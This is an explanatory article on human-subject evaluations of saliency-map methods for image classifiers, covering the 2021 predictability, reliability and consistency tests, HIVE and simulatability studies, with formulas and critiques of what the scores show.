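# Human-subject tests of saliency explanations for predictability, reliability and consistency

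## Saliency maps and the user study that proposed the three criteria

A saliency map is an overlay on an image that shows how much each region or pixel contributed to a classifier's score for one class. Researchers use these maps mostly for convolutional neural networks, a common kind of image classifier whose many layers of learned weights are hard to interpret directly. The procedures that produce the maps are called explanation methods, and different methods often highlight different parts of the same image for the same classifier. Choosing a method therefore requires a way to tell a good map from a bad one.

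In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) compared nine methods in three user tests, which they named predictability, reliability and consistency.

### Why any class can have a map

A classifier that knows 20 animals computes 20 numbers for every picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write the number for class $c$ and image $x$ as $S_c(x)$; the classifier's answer is the class with the highest one:

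$$\text{class}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_{c} S_c(x)$$

A final step, the softmax, usually turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Every class has a score, so a picture that the classifier labels "bobcat" also has scores for "tiger" and "humpback whale". Each score is a function of the same pixels, so an explanation method can draw a map for any class, showing which pixels raise or lower its score.

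This works even for classes to which the classifier assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until a network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about $10^{-20}$. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat, respectively.

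Those maps start from the raw scores before the softmax. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred raw scores when generating pictures typical of a class, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

Two of the three user tests depend on being able to choose which class a map explains. They involve the true class, which is the image's correct label, and the predicted class, which is the label the classifier gave it. When the classifier mislabels an image, the two differ, and a method can draw a map for each.

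### Grad-CAM and plain input gradients

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the feature maps inside a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer has several of these maps, and each map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones respond to things like body parts. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because it has the most meaningful patterns that can still be located in the image. The fully connected layers after it lose the spatial information.

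The computation begins by running the image through the network once. Call the $k$-th feature map of the chosen layer $A^k$ and the raw score of the class $y^c$. The next step is to find the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of $A^k$, that is, how much the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly. Averaging this over all $Z$ cells gives one weight per feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

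A large positive weight means that pattern $k$ speaks for class $c$. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them up and discards whatever is negative:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Selvaraju and colleagues include it because negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. In VGG-16, a 16-layer network that the 2021 study also used, the map is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, so it shows soft-edged blobs when enlarged to the size of the photograph.

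The class affects only the weights in the formula, not the feature maps. Suppose one feature map responds to stripes and another to a flat muzzle. For "tiger cat", the stripe map gets the high weight, so the heatmap highlights the cat; for "boxer", the muzzle map does, so the heatmap highlights the dog. A method is class-discriminative if its maps for different classes on the same image differ visibly in this way. Guided Backpropagation, an older technique that produces crisp outlines, is not class-discriminative; Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for the cat and the dog were nearly identical.

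Plain input gradients skip the feature maps and go straight to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues start from the case of a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where the size of each weight in $w_c$ directly gives the importance of one pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

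A colour image has three values of $w$ per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest absolute value of the three. A bright pixel could therefore raise or lower the score. Computing the map for one class takes one backward pass through the network.

These maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues accept that the speckle may be accurate, since the network might depend on scattered pixels. They think it more likely that the gradient fluctuates sharply over changes too small for a person to see, and they show this happening for a single pixel. Gradients can also miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no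 credit even though the output depends on nothing else.

### The nine methods

Samuel and colleagues sort their nine methods by how fine the maps are. Three give region-level maps:

- Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, as above.
- Contrastive excitation backpropagation (c-EBP), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, devised, passes a share of the class's output down through the positive connections of the network and then subtracts the map of an imaginary "not this class" unit. In their example the unsubtracted map for "elephant" also covers a zebra, and the subtraction largely removes it.
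- FullGrad, from Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, adds to the input gradients (multiplied by the image) the contributions of the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input, at every convolutional layer.

FullGrad does not quite fit this group, since its maps cover regions but also carry fine detail. Srinivas and Fleuret designed it to do both. They give the example of a bicycle, which a viewer can recognise with any single pixel missing but much less easily with a whole wheel missing, so the wheel's importance cannot be judged by considering its pixels one at a time.

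The other six give pixel-level maps. Most of them try to repair one of the two weaknesses of the plain gradient:

- Plain input gradients, which Samuel and colleagues list simply as "Saliency", take the derivative of the class score at each pixel.
- Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, so that the pixel values sum to the change in the output.
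- DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares every unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and shares out the difference, with the option of treating positive and negative parts separately.
- GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values, a notion from game theory that credits each pixel with its average effect over all orders in which one could add the pixels.
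- SmoothGrad (SG) adds random noise to copies of the image and averages their gradient maps; Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond 50 copies.
- IG-SG does the same averaging with Integrated Gradients in place of the plain gradient.

For GradientSHAP, the 2021 study cites *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP as a general scheme for giving each input feature an importance value for one prediction. Calculating these values exactly is infeasible for images, because the calculation averages over every ordering of the pixels, and a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 factorial orderings. According to *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation for Captum, a software library of explanation methods, GradientSHAP instead adds noise to the input, picks random points between a baseline and the input, and averages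 the gradients at those points, multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline. This makes it closely related in practice to Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and what a participant can judge

A saliency map may be right about the classifier but look wrong to a person, or the reverse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg drew the usual distinction between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans. They wrote about language systems, but the terms also apply to images. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct.

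An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues illustrates the difference. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hairstyles. This seems an unreasonable way to recognise a nurse, but it described the network well, because the network had learned a gender stereotype from its training pictures. A map that marked a stethoscope would have seemed reasonable to more viewers, but it would have hidden this fault. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced set of images rose from 82% to 90%.

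Participants can report directly on plausibility, because it depends on whether the map convinces them. Faithfulness is harder to learn from them, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes for written explanations in tasks that combine pictures and text. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) goes further and treats user studies as able to assess plausibility but not faithfulness. That seems too strong for studies that ask people to predict what the classifier will do, since researchers can check those predictions against its behaviour, but it holds for studies that only ask whether a map looks right.

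Computed tests of faithfulness also have problems. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image, recorded how much the class score changed and compared these changes with the saliency map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But an image with a patch missing is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may drop for that reason alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers approach through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

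User studies also differ in whether they record performance, using answers that can be right or wrong, or ratings on a scale, which have no correct answer. Selvaraju and colleagues did both. To measure performance, they showed 43 online workers a map drawn for one of two objects in a photograph and asked which object it depicted. They also asked 54 workers to rate, from the maps alone, which of two networks seemed more reliable. They could check these ratings because a benchmark had shown which network was more accurate, but most ratings of saliency maps have no such independent measure to compare against.

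The choice of measure can change which method performs best. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods with 166 participants: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME, which perturbs parts of the image and measures how the output changes. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ across the methods, but Grad-CAM helped participants most in judging the classifier, and Guided Backpropagation had the best computed scores. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that a map would help people answer a question correctly.

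### The set-up of the 2021 study

Samuel and colleagues argue for testing saliency maps with people because people are their end users. Apart from computed tests, nearly all the evidence that the maps are of value to users was anecdotal. In one such test, Adebayo and colleagues checked in 2018 whether randomising a network's weights changes its maps, as it should. Samuel and colleagues regard predictability, reliability and consistency as qualitative traits that computed tests may not be able to capture. This is a fair reason to study how users perceive the maps, but the study cannot replace a test of faithfulness, because the participants saw nothing of the classifier beyond the images and maps.

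The three questions were these:

- **Predictability:** Which of four maps, drawn for the classifier's four top-scoring classes on one image, belongs to the true class?
- **Reliability:** How far do you agree, from 1 to 5, that the maps for the true class and the predicted class justify the classifier's mistake on this image?
- **Consistency:** How far do you agree, from 1 to 5, that the maps for several images of one bird species mark the same or similar parts of the bird?

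Only the predictability question has a right answer, so its score measures performance. Someone guessing would score 25%. The reliability and consistency scores are mean ratings.

Samuel and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on two collections of photographs. For predictability and reliability they used 20 classes from Animals with Attributes 2, on which the network reached 96.6% accuracy. They chose this dataset because its backgrounds are fairly alike while its animals are not too similar. The network misclassified about one image in thirty, and the reliability test uses only those errors.

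The consistency test used the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which covers 200 species. The network trained on it reached 73.0% accuracy, and the test showed only images that this network had classified correctly. Birds in these photographs mostly perch or fly, whereas the other collection shows animals from all angles and distances, which would have made it hard to tell whether two maps marked the same part. The consistency scores therefore come from a different trained network and a finer-grained task than the predictability and reliability scores.

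Each survey had 24 questions and drew about 20 to 25 responses. The participants knew artificial intelligence and machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. They probably understood what a classifier does, which a general audience might not, without already knowing what a typical Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad picture looks like.

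## Testing predictability by asking people to find the true class's map

In each trial of the predictability test, a participant sees a photograph and four maps that one explanation method produced for the classifier's four top-scoring classes. The participant tries to pick the true class's map. The method's predictability score is the share of correct picks.

Suppose the photograph shows a tiger. Participants can see the true class, but Samuel and colleagues gave them no labels for the maps and no other context. Participants therefore do not know that one of the other maps is for "bobcat", so they cannot use the marked ears to rule it out. They can only judge which map looks most like a map for "tiger".

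The true class's map will usually also be the map for the class the network predicted, since the network misclassified only about one image in thirty. Samuel and colleagues do not report how many misclassified images the predictability test contained.

### Scores and the correction for guessing

| Explanation method | Predictability score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.9% | 0.25 |
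| Contrastive excitation backpropagation (c-EBP) | 35.8% | 0.14 |
| Plain input gradients | 31.7% | 0.09 |
| DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, SmoothGrad, IG-SG | between 23.7% and 31.7% | between −0.02 and 0.09 |
| FullGrad | 23.7% | −0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 22.2% | −0.04 |

The last column allows for the fact that guessing alone gives 25%. Suppose that a participant recognises the right map in a share $k$ of the trials and picks at random in the rest. The expected score $p$ is then

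$$p = k + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}$$

For Grad-CAM, $k$ is 0.189 divided by 0.75, or about 0.25. Participants scored about as well as they would have by recognising the right map in one trial out of four and guessing in the other three.

The formula assumes that people either know the answer or have no idea, which is rarely true of such choices. A participant who could always rule out just one of the three wrong maps would score 33.3%, and one who could always rule out two would score 50%. Grad-CAM's score is between these, so it could also come from people who were never sure of the right map but could usually rule out one or two wrong ones.

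A negative $k$ means that people did slightly worse than guessing, so it can't be read as a share of trials. When the score is this close to 25%, bad luck is the simplest explanation. A much lower score would suggest that the maps were misleading people.

Samuel and colleagues conclude from their three tests that most of the methods have the desirable qualities, though not to a high degree. This is generous for predictability, since at least two of the nine methods did no better than guessing and only Grad-CAM and c-EBP had corrected scores above 0.09.

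Participants also did better on giant pandas, gorillas and tigers than on humpback whales, polar bears and rhinoceroses. Samuel and colleagues take this as a sign that some classes are more explainable than others. The difference could also come from the other three maps in each trial, which are for the animals the classifier ranks next and so vary by class.

### What raises the score

Samuel and colleagues say that the true class's map should ideally either separate the animal from its background or highlight obviously distinctive parts. A high score therefore requires that the four maps look different from one another and that the true class's map be the one that best fits what the viewer expects. Most people probably expect the map to cover the animal.

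The second requirement can count against an accurate map. If a classifier recognised polar bears mainly by the snow around them, an accurate map for "polar bear" would mark the snow. If the map for "pig" happened to mark the bear's body, many participants would choose it, and the method would lose points even though its "polar bear" map was accurate. Samuel and colleagues make a related point about the low scores, noting that networks tell classes apart by parts, textures, colours and even backgrounds, rather than strictly by the whole object.

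They also suggest that the level of detail matters. Grad-CAM and c-EBP mark broad regions, while most of the other methods produce finely detailed maps, and the detail may have made the choice harder. FullGrad doesn't fit this explanation well, because its maps also cover regions, yet it scored below plain input gradients, whose maps are among the most speckled.

Multiplication by the image may be part of the reason. Integrated Gradients gives pixel $i$ the value

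$$(x_i - x_i') \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. Only the integral depends on the class $c$. The factor in front is the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so it is identical in all four maps and leaves the same traces of the photograph in each. FullGrad also has a term in which the gradient is multiplied by the image, whereas plain input gradients have none. This would fit the order of the three scores, but Samuel and colleagues did not test it.

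A faithful method can fail even when viewers have no wrong expectations. Suppose that a classifier's four top classes for a photograph are tiger, bobcat, lion and leopard, and that it separates them by a single number $t$, which measures how striped the animal's flank is:

$$S_{\text{tiger}} = 4t, \quad S_{\text{bobcat}} = t, \quad S_{\text{lion}} = -2t, \quad S_{\text{leopard}} = -3t$$

(Adding a constant to each score would not change the gradients.) Plain input gradients show the absolute size of the derivative at each pixel. For all four classes, this is zero outside the flank and has the same pattern within it, differing only in overall strength. The four maps are therefore identical once each is scaled to its own brightest pixel. All of them are correct, since only the flank affects any class's score, but participants can only guess, and the method scores 25%.

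These maps don't show whether the stripes raise or lower each score. A map with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones would at least separate the tiger and bobcat from the lion and leopard.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, treat this as a confusion between different questions. "Why husky?" is a pointwise question about one class, while "why husky and not shih-tzu?" is a contrastive question about two. They also distinguish explanations of a single class from explanations of a group, such as "why dog?". Fur texture may help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the classifier predicts a dog rather than a cat. They class Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients as pointwise methods. In these terms, participants in the predictability test are asked a contrastive question, but most of the maps they see are pointwise. The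 exception is c-EBP, which subtracts the evidence for "not this class".

Most computed tests have the opposite gap. They remove or add the pixels that a map marks and record how the score of a single class changes, so they do not reveal whether the map distinguishes that class from a similar one. Elisha and colleagues propose a measure for this. Take a map that is meant to show why the classifier prefers class $B$ to class $A$. They black out the top 10% of its pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and calculate the area under the curve of the difference between the two probabilities:

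$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_{\alpha}\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the image without the top share $\alpha$ of pixels, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the probabilities of classes $A$ and $B$. A high value means removing the marked pixels shifts the classifier from $B$ towards $A$. This measure of whether a map is class-discriminative does not depend on viewers' expectations, but it cannot show whether a person would notice the difference.

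A useless method can also get a perfect predictability score. Suppose a method ignored the network's workings and printed the name of the class in the corner of each map. Participants shown a tiger would pick the map labelled "tiger" and score 100% without learning anything about which pixels mattered. Real methods do not print labels, but they could give away the answer in subtler ways. For example, if a method drew stronger maps for higher-scoring classes, people could learn to pick the strongest one.

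### Methods whose maps barely change with the class

Sometimes the four maps look alike because of the saliency method rather than the classifier. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found this in many modified backpropagation methods. These methods start from the score of one class and pass "relevance" back through the network to the pixels, using their own rules instead of the ordinary gradient.

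One of the rules they studied, the $z^+$-rule, divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. This amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries, once per layer. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $C = c\gamma^T$. For any starting vector $v$,

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v) = \lambda c$$

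where $\lambda$ is just a number. The choice of class affects only $v$, so it can change the strength of the map but not its pattern, and the difference in strength disappears when the maps are scaled for display.

A network with two units per layer shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other one. One class starts with all its relevance on the left unit, and another starts with all of it on the right. After one layer, the first class has a left-right split of 60 to 40, and the second has 40 to 60. After two layers, the splits are 52 to 48 and 48 to 52. After three, they are 50.4 to 49.6 and 49.6 to 50.4, a difference too small to see in a picture.

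Sixt and colleagues saw the same effect in VGG-16. One of the affected methods produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. They also compared the true class's map with a randomly chosen class's map on 200 images, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. The affected methods scored very close to 1. The others scored from about 0.4 to 0.8, so even their maps for different classes had much in common.

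This only partly explains the 2021 scores. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM do not have the problem, because they rely on ordinary gradients. DeepLIFT modifies backpropagation, but it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, which Sixt and colleagues found prevents the collapse. Ordinary excitation backpropagation has the problem. The contrastive version that Samuel and colleagues tested introduces negative values at the final layer, which makes the maps more sensitive to the class, although the lower layers keep the same weakness. That version's second place in the predictability test fits this account, but the low score of Integrated Gradients needs another explanation.

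Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a broader theory that also covers Guided Backpropagation. They argue that these methods filter out negative terms while working back through the network, and that the remaining terms add up to something resembling the input image. For a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough units, they prove that the map is approximately the input image. In their view, such a map represents the input information that the network used, not a score for each pixel. If they are right, the maps would look sharp and recognisable to participants but would give them little help in choosing between four classes.

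A viewer who sees only one map cannot notice any of this. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a dog photograph with two maps that look essentially the same, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Rudin objects to demonstrating a method with only the correct class's map, because a sensible-looking map gives confidence in both the method and the classifier, even if the maps for all the other classes are identical and the classifier is always wrong. The predictability test avoids this problem by showing four maps side by side. However, a score near 25% could mean either that the method ignores the class or that the classifier really does use the same region for all four classes.

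### Choosing between two objects in one photograph

An earlier test by Selvaraju and colleagues also depended on telling classes apart. Online workers said which of two objects a map depicted. Every photograph contained exactly two labelled kinds of object, with a map for each. Four methods, each applied to 90 combinations of image and object, produced 360 maps, and they collected nine answers for each map.

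They tested Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution (an older technique that also gives detailed maps), and each of these multiplied pixel by pixel with Grad-CAM, but not Grad-CAM by itself. The product with Guided Backpropagation, called Guided Grad-CAM, keeps the fine detail only in the regions that Grad-CAM marks for the chosen class.

Workers identified the object in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with Deconvolution and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Combining Deconvolution with Grad-CAM also raised Deconvolution's rate to 61.23%. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Guided Backpropagation did worse than Deconvolution even though Guided Backpropagation's maps are more attractive.

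With two possible answers, guessing is right 50% of the time, so the correction is $(p - 0.5)/0.5$. Guided Grad-CAM's 61.23% becomes 0.22, slightly less than the 0.25 for Grad-CAM in the 2021 study, although its uncorrected figure is 17 points higher. Deconvolution's corrected score is 0.07, and Guided Backpropagation's is −0.11.

The tasks also differ in what a good map could show. When a photograph contains both a horse and a person, a class-discriminative method can mark the horse in one map and the person in the other. In the 2021 test, the three other classes are normally absent from the photograph, so a map for "bobcat" on a picture of a tiger can only mark parts of the tiger or the background that resemble a bobcat. It may well cover much of the same area as the map for "tiger".

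### Finding the correct prediction in HIVE

Samuel and colleagues say Grad-CAM's 43.9% shows that its maps are predictable to some extent, but that the utility of this "cannot be ascertained". One difficulty is that participants have already recognised the animal. A person who knows that a photograph shows a tiger has little practical need to pick out the tiger's map from four.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, used a similar choice for a more practical problem, finding out whether a classifier is right. HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) is a framework for comparing different kinds of explanation on the same tasks, and they used it in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In the main task, called the distinction task, participants see a photograph with four of the classifier's predictions and the explanation for each, and choose the prediction they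 think is correct. In another task, they see one prediction at a time and judge whether it seems right.

Kim and colleagues tried to stop people from answering from their own knowledge. They hid the names of the predicted classes, so that anyone who recognised the object could not simply choose its name, and used bird photographs from the CUB collection, because most people cannot identify the species. Unlike participants in the 2021 study, who had no preparation, these participants received a plain description of the explanation method and examples of its output for one correct and one incorrect prediction.

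The framework covers more than saliency maps added to a finished classifier. Besides Grad-CAM, Kim and colleagues tested BagNet, a classifier that makes a heatmap of evidence for each class and predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total. They also tested two classifiers that compare parts of the image with stored examples from the training pictures: ProtoPNet, which adds up the similarities, and ProtoTree, which uses them in a series of yes-or-no decisions. For correctly classified birds, participants chose the right answer 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

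ImageNet is a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. The results for the two heatmap methods include a score corrected for guessing, shown in brackets.

| Images in the distinction task | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, classified correctly | 71.2% (0.62) | 45.6% (0.27) |
| Birds, misclassified | 26.4% (0.02) | 32.0% (0.09) |
| ImageNet, classified correctly | 51.2% (0.35) | 38.4% (0.18) |
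| ImageNet, misclassified | 30.0% (0.07) | 26.0% (0.01) |

Grad-CAM helped people find the correct class when the classifier had also found it, but hardly at all when the classifier was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that explanations of correct predictions may be more coherent and convincing. A simpler reason, supported by another of their results, is that the maps gave some indication of the classifier's answer rather than the true class. When asked which class the classifier had predicted, participants using Grad-CAM were right for 53.6% of the misclassified birds.

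The same may be true of the 2021 test. If the classifier correctly classified nearly all of the test's images, then people asked to find the true class's map were in practice being asked to find the predicted class's map, and the 43.9% result is little evidence of how they would do on images the classifier got wrong.

Grad-CAM's 43.9% in the 2021 study is better compared with HIVE's results on correctly classified images than with the overall figure of about 40% that Kim and colleagues give for the four-way choice. That overall figure is close to Grad-CAM's ImageNet average if correct and incorrect images count equally. But the 2021 classifier was right 96.6% of the time, and weighting the same two ImageNet scores to match would give about 50%. The 2021 participants did worse than either HIVE group did on correctly classified images. Their lack of preparation may be one reason, but Grad-CAM's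 scores within HIVE differ by 20 points between birds and ImageNet, so differences in the images and the network could easily explain a gap of this size.

HIVE also gives some evidence on whether people simply choose the map that covers the object best. Kim and colleagues repeated the ImageNet studies with the true label displayed, which is closer to the 2021 test, where participants could recognise the animal. Grad-CAM's score fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% on correctly classified images and from 30.0% to 27.2% on misclassified ones. The researchers think the label may have led people to favour maps that locate the named object well, which is not necessarily a good guide to the right answer. However, they found no meaningful relationship between participants' choices and three computed measures of how well each Grad-CAM map located the object. Coverage may still have guided the 2021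 participants, who had little other information to use, but nobody has checked their choices in the same way.

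## Testing whether people can predict the classifier itself

Someone can pick the right map out of four and still be unable to predict how the classifier will label the next photograph. The choice only requires matching a map to a class on one image. To predict the classifier, people need a general rule that they can apply to new pictures, such as "it labels a photograph 'wolf' whenever there is snow".

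Simulatability is how well people can predict a classifier's output, usually on new images. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a paper on language models, distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input, such as the same photograph with part blurred.

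Simulatability is also related to faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a view of simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, in which a person, or a language model standing in for one, must predict the output from the explanation. If a map misrepresents the classifier, people who rely on it should make wrong predictions. But people can also fail with an accurate map because they can't make sense of it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) give the extreme example of an explanation that lists all the classifier's parameters, which would be entirely faithful but impossible for anyone to use.

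### Why the maps disappear at test time

Participants could also score perfectly on this test if the map revealed the answer, as with the map in the four-map test that had the class's name printed on it. Colin and colleagues therefore show maps only while participants are learning, then test them on new images without maps.

People may miss such a giveaway. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) built "oracle" maps whose pattern of highlighting mostly revealed the right answer. Participants with machine-learning experience studied 32 example pairs and then said, for 12 photographs, whether a bus-and-train detector would change its answer after part of the image was blurred. Those who saw no maps were right 56.9% of the time, those who saw oracle maps only in training 54.2%, and those who also saw them at test 68.1%. Even this last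 group was wrong almost a third of the time. The groups were small and none of these differences was statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

Having maps at test also changed how people worked. Of those who saw maps only in training, 38.9% mentioned comparing the new image with similar examples, against about 6% of those who had maps throughout. People who had maps throughout mostly described reading each map and drawing a conclusion from it. Hiding the maps at test seems to push people towards using what they learned from the examples, which is what a simulatability test is meant to measure.

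### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 online workers and analyzed the 723 who passed the screening. The screening consisted of a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and, in each test, one image whose answer was still on the screen. Each participant did one of three tasks, and each task had eight groups of about 30 people.

Participants did three rounds. Each round began with five training images, shown with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. Participants then predicted which of two possible answers the classifier would give for each of seven new images. The training examples stayed available so that memory would matter less.

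Six of the groups each saw maps from a different method: Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, input gradients, gradients multiplied by the image, or occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes. A baseline group saw no maps. A control group saw maps of what stands out visually in the image, calculated without the classifier, in case any extra picture made people pay closer attention.

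Using separate groups also avoids a practice effect. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tests the same people before and after they see a language model's explanations, so they may do better the second time simply because they have had more practice.

The score compares people who learned with maps to people who learned without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

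Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who has studied $K$ images with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is that of someone who has studied the same images without maps. The true class does not appear in the formula, so participants get credit for predicting the classifier's mistakes and none for naming the right animal when the classifier did not.

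In the task with huskies and wolves, participants who had studied five images with Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6% of the classifier's answers, against 55.7% in the baseline group. Utility-5 is the ratio of the two, 1.39. The same ratio is 1.29 after ten images (85.7/66.2) and 1.34 after fifteen (84.1/62.9). Colin and colleagues define the overall Utility as the area under the curve through these points. The plain average of the three values, 1.34, matches the figure they report.

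| Maps seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain input gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradients multiplied by the image | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement on the baseline, which is 1 by definition.

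In the husky task, participants had to find a bias. The researchers had trained the network on skewed photographs, so it judged by the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. Half of its answers in the experiment were wrong, so someone who predicted them by just naming the animal would score 50%. Grad-CAM raised average accuracy over the three rounds from about 62% to 82%.

In the leaf task, a network separated two plant families that people without training cannot easily tell apart, and the maps were meant to show how it did so. Three methods gave significant improvements, but Grad-CAM (1.10) and Integrated Gradients (1.11) scored so similarly that the difference in significance between them should not count for much. Because the baseline group already averaged about 75%, perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only about 1.33, compared with about 1.6 in the husky task.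 The scores can be used to rank methods within a task, but comparing their sizes across tasks would be a mistake.

The third task used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, two classes that the network often confused. Half of the network's answers were again wrong, and no method beat the baseline.

The methods' ranking also changed with the task. Plain input gradients were among the worst for huskies and the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the relevant feature matters. A snowy background is large, and plain gradients break it into specks, whereas Grad-CAM marks it as one region. The leaf network seemed to use veins and edges, which are too fine for Grad-CAM's coarse grid. A single ranking, such as the one from the 2021 predictability test (Grad-CAM first, plain gradients third), is therefore a poor guide to which method would help someone predict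 a particular classifier.

### Maps show where, not what

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons why the maps failed in the fox task, including that the maps were not faithful enough. Faithfulness scores from a standard pixel-removal test did not explain the failure, and in the other two tasks the least useful methods were among those with the best scores. Two other computed measures of faithfulness predicted Utility no better.

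Another possible explanation was that the maps were too complicated to read. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity from its size as a JPEG, since simpler images compress into smaller files. Simpler maps were associated with higher Utility in one task, but the fox maps were not noticeably more complicated than the others.

Their preferred explanation is that a saliency map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what it found there. A map that marks a fox's ears does not show whether the network responds to pointed ears, narrow ears or the colour of the fur. In the husky task, the location is nearly enough, because anyone can see that the marked region is snow in one picture and grass in another. With the foxes, the maps may mark the same part of both animals, and the viewer must still work out which detail matters.

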